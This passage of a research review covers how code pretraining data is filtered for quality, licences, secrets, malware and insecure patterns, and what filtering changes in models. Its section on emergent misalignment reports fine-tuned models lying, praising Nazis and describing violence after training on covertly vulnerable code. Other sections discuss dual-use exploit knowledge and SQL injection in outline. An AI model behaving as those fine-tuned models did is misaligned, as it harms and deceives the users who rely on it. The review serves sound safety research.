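- Clarity: little repetition and no leftover debugging output.
- Reusability: no syntax or logical errors, little data written into the code, and functions that other projects could use.

The judge explains its assessment and then rates the file from 1 to 10. A file gets a 0 regardless of the other criteria if it is mostly configuration or data, contains hardly any logic, or was generated automatically.

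DeepSeek-V2-Chat, an open-weight model, rated 222,066 files in 21 languages this way. The team had compared it with GPT-4 Turbo and another DeepSeek model, and the three gave similar scores. To save computing time on the full collection, the team used DeepSeek-V2-Chat's ratings to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that gives each file a single score, a technique called distillation. The team then removed roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files, which left about one trillion tokens in 89 languages.

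On 1,178 test files, the small scorer's ratings differed from the judge's by 0.91 points on average. The difference rises to 1.37 if every rating from 0 to 10 counts equally, so the scorer is less accurate for rare ratings. The team notes that files deserving a 0 are still hard to identify. This is a drawback because the filter should remove those files first.

To show that the model-based filter helps, the team plots benchmark scores during pretraining with the filter and with only minimal cleaning rules. The benchmarks measure only programming skill.

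Like UniFilter, the scorer rates quality rather than safety. None of its criteria mentions harm, so neatly written, reusable ransomware could get a high rating. Developers could add security rules to the prompt and train a new scorer, but the judge might overlook flaws in tidy code. The team gives the example of a well-documented function that tests whether a temperature is both below 0 and above 1, and argues that people easily miss such errors. A model could miss a security flaw for the same reason.

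### Handwritten rules

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, relied on more than 130 handwritten rules instead. Some apply to any text file, others to all code, and others to one of eight common languages. Typical examples are:

| The filter removes a file if | Reason |
|---|---|
| More than 40% of its characters are hexadecimal | It is probably encoded data |
| More than 1% of its lines are placeholders such as "TODO" | A model may learn to write placeholders instead of code |
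| More than 40% of its lines contain "assert" | It is probably a simple, repetitive test |
| It is a Python file that a parser can't process | It contains a syntax error |
| It is a Python file and more than 30% of its lines import other code | It has little logic of its own |

To tune a rule, the team looked at the files that only this rule removed. If these weren't the kind of file the rule was meant to catch, the team adjusted the threshold or dropped the rule. It then ran a language model on a sample of the remaining data and inspected the files the model predicted best and worst. Developers could tune a safety constitution in the same way, since the first check shows what each rule removes that the others don't.

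A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned faster from the resulting data than from the training part of The Stack v2, an earlier open corpus. This comparison covers the whole pipeline, including stricter removal of duplicates, so it doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

ByteDance's team objects that handwritten rules conflict with one another and are expensive to maintain for dozens of languages. However, a percentage is easier to verify than a model's rating because anyone can recalculate it. Developers can also combine the two methods. Ant Group's team, in *Every Sample Matters* (2025), used rules, model ratings and human ratings, and admitted a new dataset only if adding it improved a small model's scores on coding benchmarks. The same trial could include a security test.

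### Measuring what a file teaches

A third approach ignores how a file looks and measures what it does to the model. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, define the influence of a file x as

I(x) = L(M) − L(M trained for one step on x)

Here L is the loss of model M, which measures how badly M predicts the solutions to a set of programming problems. If one training step on the file lowers the loss, the file has helped and its influence is positive.

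They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and measured the influence of another 20,000 files. For most tasks, continued training on the better half of the files gave better results than training on the worse half. However, the problems used to measure influence came from the same benchmarks as the final test, which favours the method.

They also tested whether scores that are easier to obtain could identify the helpful files. GPT-4o's ratings of educational value could not, and average influence fell slightly as the rating rose from 1 to 4. A small model trained to predict influence did little better. Its predictions had a rank correlation of at most 0.16 with the measured values (1 would be perfect agreement), and choosing files by them was no better than random.

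This casts some doubt on model ratings like those in *Seed-Coder* but doesn't refute them. ByteDance's team removed only the worst tenth, and a rating can identify very bad files without ranking the good ones correctly. One training step on a small model may also poorly predict a file's effect over a long training run.

Influence also depends on the task. Files that helped with short general problems tended to hurt performance on a data science benchmark. To select files that teach secure habits, developers could measure how training on each file changes the model's loss on examples of secure code. Xing and colleagues didn't try this, and it would take a great deal of compute because every file needs its own training step and test.

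### A constitution with four rules

A short safety constitution for code shows why one judge isn't enough. Each of these four rules needs a different instrument:

| Rule | Instrument | What the instrument can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| No hard-coded passwords | Pattern search | Whether a password is real |
| No database query built by joining strings | Static analysis | Whether an outsider can control the strings, in every possible program |
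| No code under a licence that forbids this use | Licence metadata and duplicate detection | Whether the uploader had the right to grant the licence |
| No program intended to damage other people's systems | Context and judgment | What the author intended |

The Stack v2 is a good test case because BigCode documented its cleaning in detail. BigCode, a collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built the dataset from an archive of public code and trained the StarCoder2 models on it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes steps that correspond to the first, third and fourth rules, but none that checks for the insecure queries covered by the second.

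### Passwords

Pattern search looks for text with a characteristic form, such as a variable called "password" followed by a quoted string. It works well for access keys with a fixed format but is less reliable for passwords that look like ordinary words. It also flags harmless placeholders such as "your-password-here".

For an earlier BigCode model, *SantaCoder* (2023) built a test set of 400 files likely to contain personal data or secrets. It used a pattern search tool to find keys and corrected the labels by hand. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues used StarPII, a trained model that finds passwords, keys, names, email addresses, usernames and IP addresses. Huang and colleagues used patterns instead. Both teams replaced what they found and kept the rest of the file.

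Replacing a password with a placeholder protects its owner, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to write passwords into programs, because the file still contains a line that sets a password to a fixed value. To prevent this, developers have to remove such files or rewrite them so that the program gets the password from elsewhere.

### Database queries

Suppose a website looks up a customer by joining three strings: the start of a database query, the name the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. A visitor can type a quotation mark followed by more query language, and the database may execute it and return every customer's data. This attack is called SQL injection.

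A static analyser parses the program into a tree and follows the data from where it enters (the name field) to where the program uses it (the database). It flags any path it finds without a safeguard. Researchers have tried one such tool, Bandit, as a filter for training data.

The rule as written is easy to check because joined strings are visible in the code. But it also forbids joining two fixed strings, which is harmless. Developers want to forbid only queries that an outsider can change, and whether an outsider can change a query depends on how the program behaves.

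Copied libraries also complicate filtering. In a demonstration in *Vulnerabilities Mapping based on OWASP-SANS* (2020), 90% of the issues that a commercial analyser reported were in outside libraries, not in the project's own code. A filter that removes a whole repository for any reported issue would discard many projects because of code their developers didn't write. Judging each file separately makes more sense.

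### What does Rice's theorem rule out?

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checking program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a certain way. The only exceptions are behaviors that all programs share or that none have.

No program can perfectly check whether source code follows the rule "never deletes the user's files". If such a checker existed, it could also determine, for any calculation, whether it ever ends. Someone could write a program that performs the calculation and then deletes the files. That program would break the rule only if the calculation ended. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every calculation.

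The theorem also applies to language models, since they are programs. Developers cannot get around it by running the code, because a test only shows what the code does with one input on one day, and malware can be written to activate only on a certain date.

But the theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, so a tool can still check with perfect accuracy whether a file contains a certain string or licence text. Even for behaviour, the theorem implies only that every checker must fail on some programs, and most programs may still be easy to judge.

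A checker can also be designed to flag every program that it can't prove safe. It then misses no violations, as long as it models the programming language correctly, but it raises false alarms. Suppose 2% of files contain an insecure query and the checker can prove that 90% of the others are safe. Developers would then remove 11.8% of the files (the 2% with an insecure query and 9.8% that are harmless but couldn't be proved safe), so about five out of six removed files would be harmless. A company checking its own product would find this many false alarms tiresome, but someone filtering a large corpus may not mind, because the model can learn from other files. In practice, many checkers are designed to allow some misses so that they raise fewer false alarms.

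The fourth rule would be a problem even without Rice's theorem, because a checker that could determine everything a program does still couldn't determine what its author wanted it for.

### Licences and copies

Lozhkov and colleagues first looked up each repository's licence in public metadata, but 96.93% of repositories had no entry. For these they used ScanCode, which compares files with a large collection of licence texts and detection rules (*From One to Hundreds*, 2020). They applied each licence they found to all files in the same folder and its subfolders.

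They kept files under permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and excluded files under commercial or copyleft licences. Copyleft licences typically require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it under the same terms. It isn't obvious which licences count as permissive. According to BigCode's *the stack dedup*, the first release of the original Stack included three copyleft licences that the next release dropped.

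Unlike the first version, The Stack v2 includes files with no detected licence. Copyright normally reserves the rights to the author, so a missing licence does not give permission to use the code. A rule against "code under a licence that forbids this use" does not cover such files, so whoever writes the constitution has to state separately whether to keep them.

Licence labels can also be wrong. *MixtureVitae* (2025) points out that a repository's permissive licence doesn't necessarily cover the libraries copied into it. Duplicate detection can help find such copies. The Stack v2's pipeline splits each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens and treats two files as near-duplicates if about 70% of the distinct sequences in the pair appear in both. Short fingerprints let it estimate this percentage without comparing every pair of files. If one copy is in a permissive project and another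 is in a copyleft project, the permissive label is suspect.

However, the pipeline uses duplicate detection only to keep one copy from each group, preferably from the repository with the most stars (GitHub's version of likes) and copies. To apply the licence rule properly, developers would have to compare the licences in each group before discarding the other copies. They would also have to do this before deleting copyright notices, a step in Huang and colleagues' pipeline. More than 15% of their code files began with such a notice, which is repetitive as training data but useful as evidence for a licence check.

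Authors could also ask BigCode to leave out their code. BigCode removed 22,066 files from The Stack v2 after requests from 91 users and organisations. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on the previous generation of models, notes that an opt-out covers only the named repository, not copies elsewhere.

### The same scanner in two repositories

A network scanner sends short requests to a range of addresses and lists the computers that respond. Suppose a university course on network security includes one as an exercise, and a malware collection contains the same file next to a program that attacks every computer on the list. A judge that receives only the file has to give both copies the same verdict, but one that receives the whole repository can accept the first and reject the second. Even then it needs some judgment, since researchers also collect malware to build defences against it.

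Removing duplicates before judging the files can lead to the wrong result. If the malware collection has more stars, the pipeline keeps the collection's copy of the scanner and drops the university's. If the judge then rejects the collection, the training data loses the scanner entirely, including as course material. Developers could judge everything before removing duplicates, but nearly 75% of the files that Huang and colleagues collected were exact copies, so the judge would have about four times as much to process. It would take less computation to keep a list of all the repositories that contain each file and give that list to the judge.

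Whether the two copies need different verdicts also depends on how the model trains. A model that trains on single files learns the same thing from either copy, so removing only the malicious one leaves the knowledge in place. StarCoder2 trained on whole repositories, with the repository's name and file paths included about half the time. In that kind of training, the scanner appears with a lesson in one copy and with an attack in the other, so the model could learn different things about its use from each. Developers should therefore judge code in the same units they train on.

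Existing malware filters don't check for any of this. Lozhkov and colleagues ran ClamAV, an antivirus program that compares files with signatures of known malware, and left out signatures that often cause false alarms. This removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. *Granite Code Models* describes a scan with the same program. Like hash matching for images, signatures mostly find what someone has already identified, so the low share doesn't prove that the remaining files are harmless. The StarCoder team gave the same warning about the first Stack, in which another tool had flagged only 654 files.

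Using several scanners doesn't solve the problem either. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) collects results from three kinds of scanner on more than 67,000 add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and reports that the scanners disagree. People have confirmed that some of the add-ons are malicious, but the team hasn't released those labels, so outsiders can't yet use them to check which scanner is right.

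### After The Stack v2

In late 2025, the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* still called The Stack v2 the industry standard. Hugging Face has since released The Stack v3. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article about the release, the raw corpus grew from 67.5 to 113.7 terabytes, and the part meant for training has about 4.9 trillion tokens. The article warns that the dataset may include malicious code.

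The new version makes some of the checks above easier. Hugging Face's *stack v3 full* lists each file's path, licences and group of duplicates separately from its content. Developers can compare the licences of all copies of a file, or find every repository that contains a scanner.

Insecure code still gets little attention in data filtering. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual steps for cleaning code corpora as identifying the language, screening licences and metadata, and removing duplicates and generated or sensitive content. A program with an insecure database query can pass all of these steps.

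Developers also reuse each other's filters. According to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), Nvidia built the first version of another large corpus, Nemotron-Pretraining-Code, by keeping only permissively licensed files from GitHub, removing duplicates and then applying OpenCoder's filters, which left about 220 billion tokens. The Korean company SK Telecom used the second version to train a model. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company masks personal data in the text it collects itself, but doesn't process public datasets again because their publishers already handle personal data. Relying on the publisher's filters saves work, but anything they miss, or were never designed to detect, can end up in every model trained on the corpus.

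## What happens to a model when insecure or malicious code is removed?

Developers may remove insecure or malicious code so that a model writes safer programs, behaves better in general, or is less able to attack computer systems. Each goal needs its own test, because a filter that makes a model's programs safer may leave its ability to break into a server unchanged.

### Does the model write safer programs?

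Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, used Bandit, a static analyser for Python, to check 113,811 Python functions with descriptions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of GitHub code. Bandit flagged 6,965, about 6%, for problems such as hard-coded passwords and outdated cryptography. Xia and Alalfi fine-tuned one copy of the code model CodeT5 on all the functions and another on the 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged. They then gave both models five descriptions of tasks in which programmers often make security mistakes.

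On three of the five tasks, neither model wrote a meaningful function, so security could not be rated. For example, when asked to run a shell command, the model trained on the unfiltered data repeated the same two lines 54 times. On a fourth task, both models wrote correct and safe code. The comparison therefore rests on a single database query. The model trained on the unfiltered data built the query by joining strings, which allows SQL injection. The other model used placeholders, which prevent it, but repeated the same condition many times. Both queries needed corrections before they would run. Xia and Alalfi call their results "weak but supporting evidence".

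Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, made the same kind of comparison with almost 40 times as many functions. They checked 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack with Semgrep, another static analyser, using 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions, or 5%, and found syntax errors in another 37,253. They fine-tuned one copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Coder on all the functions and another copy on those that passed. Each model then wrote 551,641 functions from descriptions.

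Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the model trained on all the data and 2.16% of those from the model trained on the cleaned data. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, the first model solved 51% and the second 50%. That difference could easily be chance, so filtering did not measurably reduce programming skill.

However, most of Semgrep's findings are about untidy code, not security. The paper gives the total number of findings and the share of each kind, from which one can calculate approximate counts:

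| Kind of finding | Trained on everything | Trained on cleaned data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |
| All | 73,251 | 22,466 | 69% |

Security findings fell from about nine to five per 1,000 generated functions, a useful improvement but much smaller than a reader would expect from the headline figure. This may be partly because DeepSeek-Coder had already trained on two trillion tokens, mostly code, before the experiment. Without any fine-tuning, its code had about 5,100 security findings, slightly more than after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data. The insecure patterns therefore probably came from pretraining, and fine-tuning on cleaner functions only partly corrected them. Some of the test descriptions may also have required risky operations,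 such as running a command, so that any function matching the description would be flagged.

Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to grade the results, a weakness that *No Safe Dose* shares in its work on images. The model may have learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep detects while still making mistakes it can't detect. Two members of the team checked 400 findings by hand and considered 97.75% of them correct, but this doesn't show how many flaws Semgrep missed. A correct finding isn't always a security risk, either. In one of the paper's examples, one model hashes a vehicle's listing number with MD5, an outdated algorithm, and the other uses the more secure SHA-256. Semgrep flags MD5, but that matters only if someone could gain from forging the hash. The team also trained just one model on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results vary between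 training runs.

Two other results support this. In *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025), three models produced 61% to 83% fewer code smells after fine-tuning on a cleaned dataset than on the original. Code smells are signs of poor design that make a program harder to maintain. Cotroneo and colleagues instead added vulnerable functions to a small training set, and Improta and colleagues report that the rate of vulnerable output grew more than proportionally.

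O'Brien and colleagues conjectured that filtering works poorly for propensities. Insecure coding seems to be a propensity, but it may be an exception to this pattern because the cleaned data still shows a safe way to do the same job. A model that doesn't train on MD5 examples can learn from the many functions that use SHA-256. Removing toxic text, by contrast, doesn't teach a model how to respond to a toxic request.

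In all of these experiments, the fine-tuned models had already learned to program from unfiltered code. No team seems to have pretrained one code model with insecure code and another without it, then compared the security of the programs the models write.

### Flawed code as a bad example

Deleting insecure code also removes material that could teach a model what to avoid. For *Secure-Instruct* (2025), a language model used descriptions of known types of weakness to write vulnerable code for each, then repaired it. The training method rewards secure patterns and penalises the vulnerable versions. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with real vulnerabilities and has a model write the repairs. Its method rewards individual tokens, because a vulnerable program and a safe one may differ by only a few characters. Both papers report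 more secure code, which suggests that developers should move flagged functions to a separate, labelled collection for later training instead of deleting them.

Developers can also change the model's instructions instead of its training data. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, gave 250 harmless programming tasks to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when the prompt asked for secure code and listed the relevant weaknesses, Semgrep found a vulnerability in 23% of the programs on average. The rate is probably lower for everyday requests, because the team chose tasks that tend to produce flaws. A language model then rephrased such tasks into about 80,000 variants, and an optimisation program repeatedly revised the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) to reduce Semgrep's findings. The best prompts cut vulnerabilities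 by up to 48% without making the programs fail more of their tests.

Filtering has less of an advantage over later safeguards, such as a system prompt, for secure code than for removing knowledge about weapons. A hostile user could easily delete a system prompt, but someone who asks for a program generally wants it to be secure and has no reason to delete the prompt.

### Can insecure code make a model hostile?

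In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant answers with vulnerable code. The user hasn't asked for a vulnerability, and the assistant doesn't mention it. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it.

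The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions that the original team had selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. The fairer estimate is the 6% rate on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, testing them on 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the version fine-tuned on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and killing them. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but the only open models that did so in both training runs were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more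 than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. If model size explains these results, experiments on small models will tend to underestimate the problem.

A model can learn to write insecure code without behaving badly in general. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, an earlier copy had already learned at least 90% of the insecure coding task without becoming significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Stopping those runs early would therefore have prevented the hostile answers, but the models would still have written vulnerable programs.

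### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant answers the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gives the same insecure answers as before, but the user has asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing it to students. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment. The team's explanation was that secretly giving flawed code to someone who wants a working program implies bad intentions, but giving it to a teacher who asked for an example doesn't.

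A filter that checks only the code can't distinguish the harmful dataset from the educational one, because the code is identical, as with the network scanner in two repositories. A filter would need the request, the comments and the surrounding documentation to judge what the code might teach a model about behaviour. Xia and Alalfi's and Improta and colleagues' pipelines both removed comments, which would make this harder.

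The educational context doesn't remove the problem completely. Dubiński and colleagues asked their models the usual questions, adding a sentence about preparing teaching materials and a note that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational dataset then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so without the additions. For GPT-4o, the rate with the additions was 0.3%. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case.

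Another experiment trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to what an imperfect filter leaves behind. The models were tested with and without a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | 25.0% |
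| 90% | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. With the coding prompt, some misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. A developer who removed most of the insecure examples could therefore see good results on a standard test while the model still misbehaved in programming sessions. Adding good data afterwards worked better, as GPT-4o models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt.

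Developers may do better to select fine-tuning examples by their effect on the model than to remove every flawed example. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored examples of bad advice by their estimated influence on misalignment. Filtering by this score could greatly reduce or increase misalignment, and a simpler harmfulness score also identified important examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested half-harmful, half-benign datasets, including one with insecure code, and found that harmful examples of the same kind differ in how much misalignment they cause. Static analysers do not measure these differences.

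### Would filtering the pretraining data prevent it?

All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, where a few thousand similar conversations change how an existing assistant behaves. Pretraining code, by contrast, mostly consists of files in which no assistant deceives a user, and only about 1% of the functions in Improta and colleagues' dataset had a security finding. Dubiński and colleagues think diluted examples could cause similar hidden misalignment in realistic pretraining, but they did not test this.

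*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a pretraining filter that removed text about AI systems rather than insecure code. Filtering, or adding more text about well-behaved AI, made models behave better at first. The researchers then fine-tuned four models with different pretraining data on three narrow, harmful datasets, including one of risky financial advice. Each dataset made all four models misaligned. A cleaner corpus may therefore improve a model's initial behaviour without making it resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

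The hostile character may also come from training data unrelated to code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified internal features that cause misaligned answers in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an ordinary model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The team then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency among the highest-ranked. The documents came from a substitute corpus because the models' developers haven't disclosed their training data. If the result is right, removing insecure code would leave these stories in the corpus, and removing them too would mean losing a great deal of fiction.

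The form of the text could matter too. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues traced similar features to pretraining documents and found that synthetic instructions with responses, or phrasing typical of a model, seemed important for producing misaligned behaviour. If so, ordinary source files are a less likely cause than generated conversations about code, which developers increasingly include in training data.

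One small experiment suggests that pretraining matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version, and varied the share of misaligned data in pretraining. For tasks that were hard to learn, misalignment spread to other areas only if pretraining had included enough of the misaligned version. According to the paper, a full test of this kind with large language models would be far too expensive. No published experiment seems to have measured how removing insecure code from a pretraining corpus affects a model's general behaviour.

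### Knowledge that helps both attack and repair

To fix a vulnerability, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, divides this knowledge into three levels. It has 430 tasks from vulnerable software, each with all three. One of its examples is a known flaw in the programming language PHP:

| Level | What it does in the PHP example | Use in repair | Use in attack |
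|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Explains the flaw and its cause | Shows what to fix | Shows where to look |
| Proof of concept | Makes PHP crash | Confirms the flaw, and later the repair | Gives a starting point for an exploit |
| Exploit | Opens remote access to the server | Shows how serious the flaw is | Takes control of the server |

A constitution could allow analysis and proofs of concept but forbid exploits. This boundary is hard to apply because public repositories often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently. A judge would have to work out what each program achieves, which may depend on the target system. The filter might also remove little ability, because a model that can analyse flaws and write ordinary programs may be able to write exploits without having seen examples. Even a published repair can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to find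 the flaw.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps hazardous text but labels it. The researchers sorted sentences from cybersecurity documents into practical attack instructions and conceptual or defensive discussion, then used the two groups to calculate a "hazard" direction, much as Friedrich and colleagues calculated an unsafe direction for image prompts. During further training, they put a special marker before each sentence that was far enough along this direction. They later trained the model to associate the marker with the hazardous answers and to refuse the questions when the marker was absent.

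Ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge for biology, but for cybersecurity the researchers added 4,173 cybersecurity documents. Harmless security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse too much. A filter that removes documents would probably also have difficulty separating the two, and could make a model worse at finding and fixing flaws as well as at attacking.

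The size of that loss is unknown, because no published experiment seems to have removed cyber-related data from a pretraining corpus and then measured the model's skill at both attack and repair. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls interventions in pretraining data an effective way to limit knowledge about cyber and biological attacks, but warns that experiments are expensive and error-prone. The controlled experiments on filtering knowledge are mostly about biology and medicine, so the evidence for its claim about cyberattacks is weaker.

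Developers' public accounts don't show how removing insecure or malicious code affects a model. O'Brien and colleagues cite public statements from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others about filtering pretraining data for harmful content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and says that detecting individual kinds of harm will come later. It does not list attack code among the material removed. BigCode's antivirus scan of The Stack v2 did target malware, but BigCode did not train a second model without the scan to measure its effect.

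Developers could also try to confine dual-use knowledge to a small set of the model's parameters, using training methods described in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They could then delete these parameters from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users. This would suit cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. But the method still needs labels for the dual-use data, and if attack and repair depend on the same skills, deleting the parameters would weaken both.

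### Can practice replace what the filter removed?

Cybersecurity is also easier than biology for a model to practise. A biology experiment needs a laboratory and may take weeks, but a program can check within seconds whether an input crashes other software. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. If developers let it practise on vulnerable software, it could learn methods that were not in its pretraining data.

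*CyberFactory* (2026) shows how developers can add such skills. It turns public records of real vulnerabilities into exercises whose results a computer can check. The exercises cover writing proofs of concept, repairing flaws and answering security questions, so the same records serve attack and defence. A teacher model solved problems by following a written procedure for inspecting code, testing ideas and refining them. OpenAegis, the model trained on this data, worked in a similar way without the procedure. The paper leaves an equally rigorous test of repair to future work, so it doesn't show whether attack and repair improved by the same amount.

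Later training can teach security skills even through tasks on other subjects. *SecPI* (2026) trained models to reason about security while programming. The training still helped when it excluded all security-related tasks, provided the remaining tasks were realistic. The written reasoning for those tasks still contained security analysis, which the model could learn from. Training on simpler competition-style problems made the code less secure and less functional overall. A filter that removes security tasks by topic would have let the realistic tasks through. The test measured how well models write secure code, though, and the same training may not make them better at attacks.

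Anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can train it on the documents that filtering removed. Glarou and Jaggi name cyber misuse as one motive for their work but ran their tests on medical text. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on filtered data needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Their additional training against medical text raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is still very little. Learning to predict text this well is easier than acquiring a practical skill, so these figures can't be applied directly to hacking. But public vulnerability records are plentiful, and an attacker would probably find them easier to collect than dangerous biology papers.

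Neither *CyberFactory* nor *SecPI* started with a model whose pretraining data lacked security material, so these results don't prove that practice can fully replace the knowledge that filtering removes. A direct test would pretrain two models on filtered data and two on unfiltered data, then have one model from each pair practise on vulnerable software. If practice closed most of the gap in attack skill between the filtered and unfiltered models, developers who want to limit that skill would have to control the practice material as strictly as the pretraining data.

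## Can knowledge removed from text return through another modality?

A large corpus often contains the same information in several forms, so a model may still learn the content of a passage removed from the text from a scanned page or a recorded lecture. O'Brien and colleagues didn't face this problem because their corpus and models were text-only. In a multimodal model, the risk depends on how developers build it and on how much of what it learns from images or audio it can put into words.

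### Two ways to build a multimodal model

In late fusion, developers start with a language model and an encoder that are already trained. The encoder converts pictures or sound into lists of numbers, and developers train a small connector to translate these into a form the language model can process. LLaVA, a widely used open family of vision-language models, connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model this way. Many speech models use the encoder from a speech recogniser in the same way.

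Filtered content can enter such a model through four sets of data: the language model's training text, the encoder's training data, the pairs that train the connector, and the questions and answers used for later fine-tuning. Developers often download the language model and the encoder from someone else, in which case they can filter only the connector pairs and the fine-tuning data. If they freeze the language model while attaching the encoder, the model's answers to text-only questions stay the same, because a text prompt doesn't pass through the connector. Missing knowledge can return to those answers only if later training updates the language model.

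In early fusion, developers train one model on all modalities from the start. A copy of the removed knowledge in any modality can therefore change weights that the model also uses for text, but the developers control the whole corpus and can filter it all before training. Some early-fusion models, called unified models, also generate pictures. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, describes a shift from late fusion towards unified models, although most teams still build unified models by extending a finished language model.

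What a model learns from a picture also depends on what it is trained to produce. If the training data for a vision-language model, which produces text, pairs a photographed slide with the caption "Workshop, day two", the model learns to write the caption, but this does little to teach it what the slide says. If the slide is paired with a transcription, the model learns to write every word on it. A unified model, which produces images as well as text, may also learn to draw the slide.

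### One passage in six forms

Suppose developers want a model that knows nothing about crystalline glazes, which grow visible crystals on pottery in the kiln. They remove a passage that says to heat the pot to 1,260 °C, cool it quickly to 1,080 °C and hold it there for four hours. The same instructions may occur elsewhere in the corpus:

| Copy | What a text-only filter receives | What would reveal the passage |
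|---|---|---|
| Web page | The whole passage | Nothing more needed |
| Scanned page of a handbook | Nothing, or the title of the file | Text recognition |
| Photographed slide | A caption such as "Workshop, day two" | Text recognition, with more errors if the photo is blurred |
| Labelled diagram | A caption such as "Firing curve" | Text recognition for the numbers, a vision-language model for their meaning |
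| Spoken lecture | The title, and perhaps subtitles | Speech recognition |
| Comment in a kiln-control program | The comment, if the filter also covers code | Nothing more needed |

A text-only filter therefore receives the complete passage in at most three of the six cases: the web page, the comment if the filter also covers code, and the lecture if it has subtitles. Developers usually process code separately from web pages, so they would have to add the rule about glazes to both pipelines. Deleting the comment wouldn't remove all the information, because the program still contains the two temperatures and the four hours as settings.

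Filtering misses some copies even in ordinary text. Rathi and Radford cite earlier data-cleaning work that found unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents. For example, a travel blog post about visiting a potter might include the firing instructions in one paragraph, and a filter that gives the whole post a single score could miss them.

### What would transcription add?

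Developers could transcribe pictures of text with optical character recognition (OCR) and recordings with speech recognition, then run the text judge on the transcripts. This would work fairly well for the scanned page, the slide and the lecture. From the diagram, however, OCR might return only "1,260 °C", "1,080 °C" and "4 h", without the curve that connects them, and a judge can't identify the subject as pottery from those three numbers.

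Transcripts would also help developers find copies of what they have already removed. Once the judge rejects the web page, a search for near-duplicates could find the handbook page it was copied from, but probably not the lecture, because the speaker explains the same steps in different words.

The company Reflection already uses OCR on a very large scale, but to gain training data rather than to make its model safer. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* says that PDFs make up a large fraction of the corpus for Beam, a text model. Reflection converts each page to an image and has a vision-language model transcribe it. Transcription takes about twice as long as producing the images, so it limits the system's speed.

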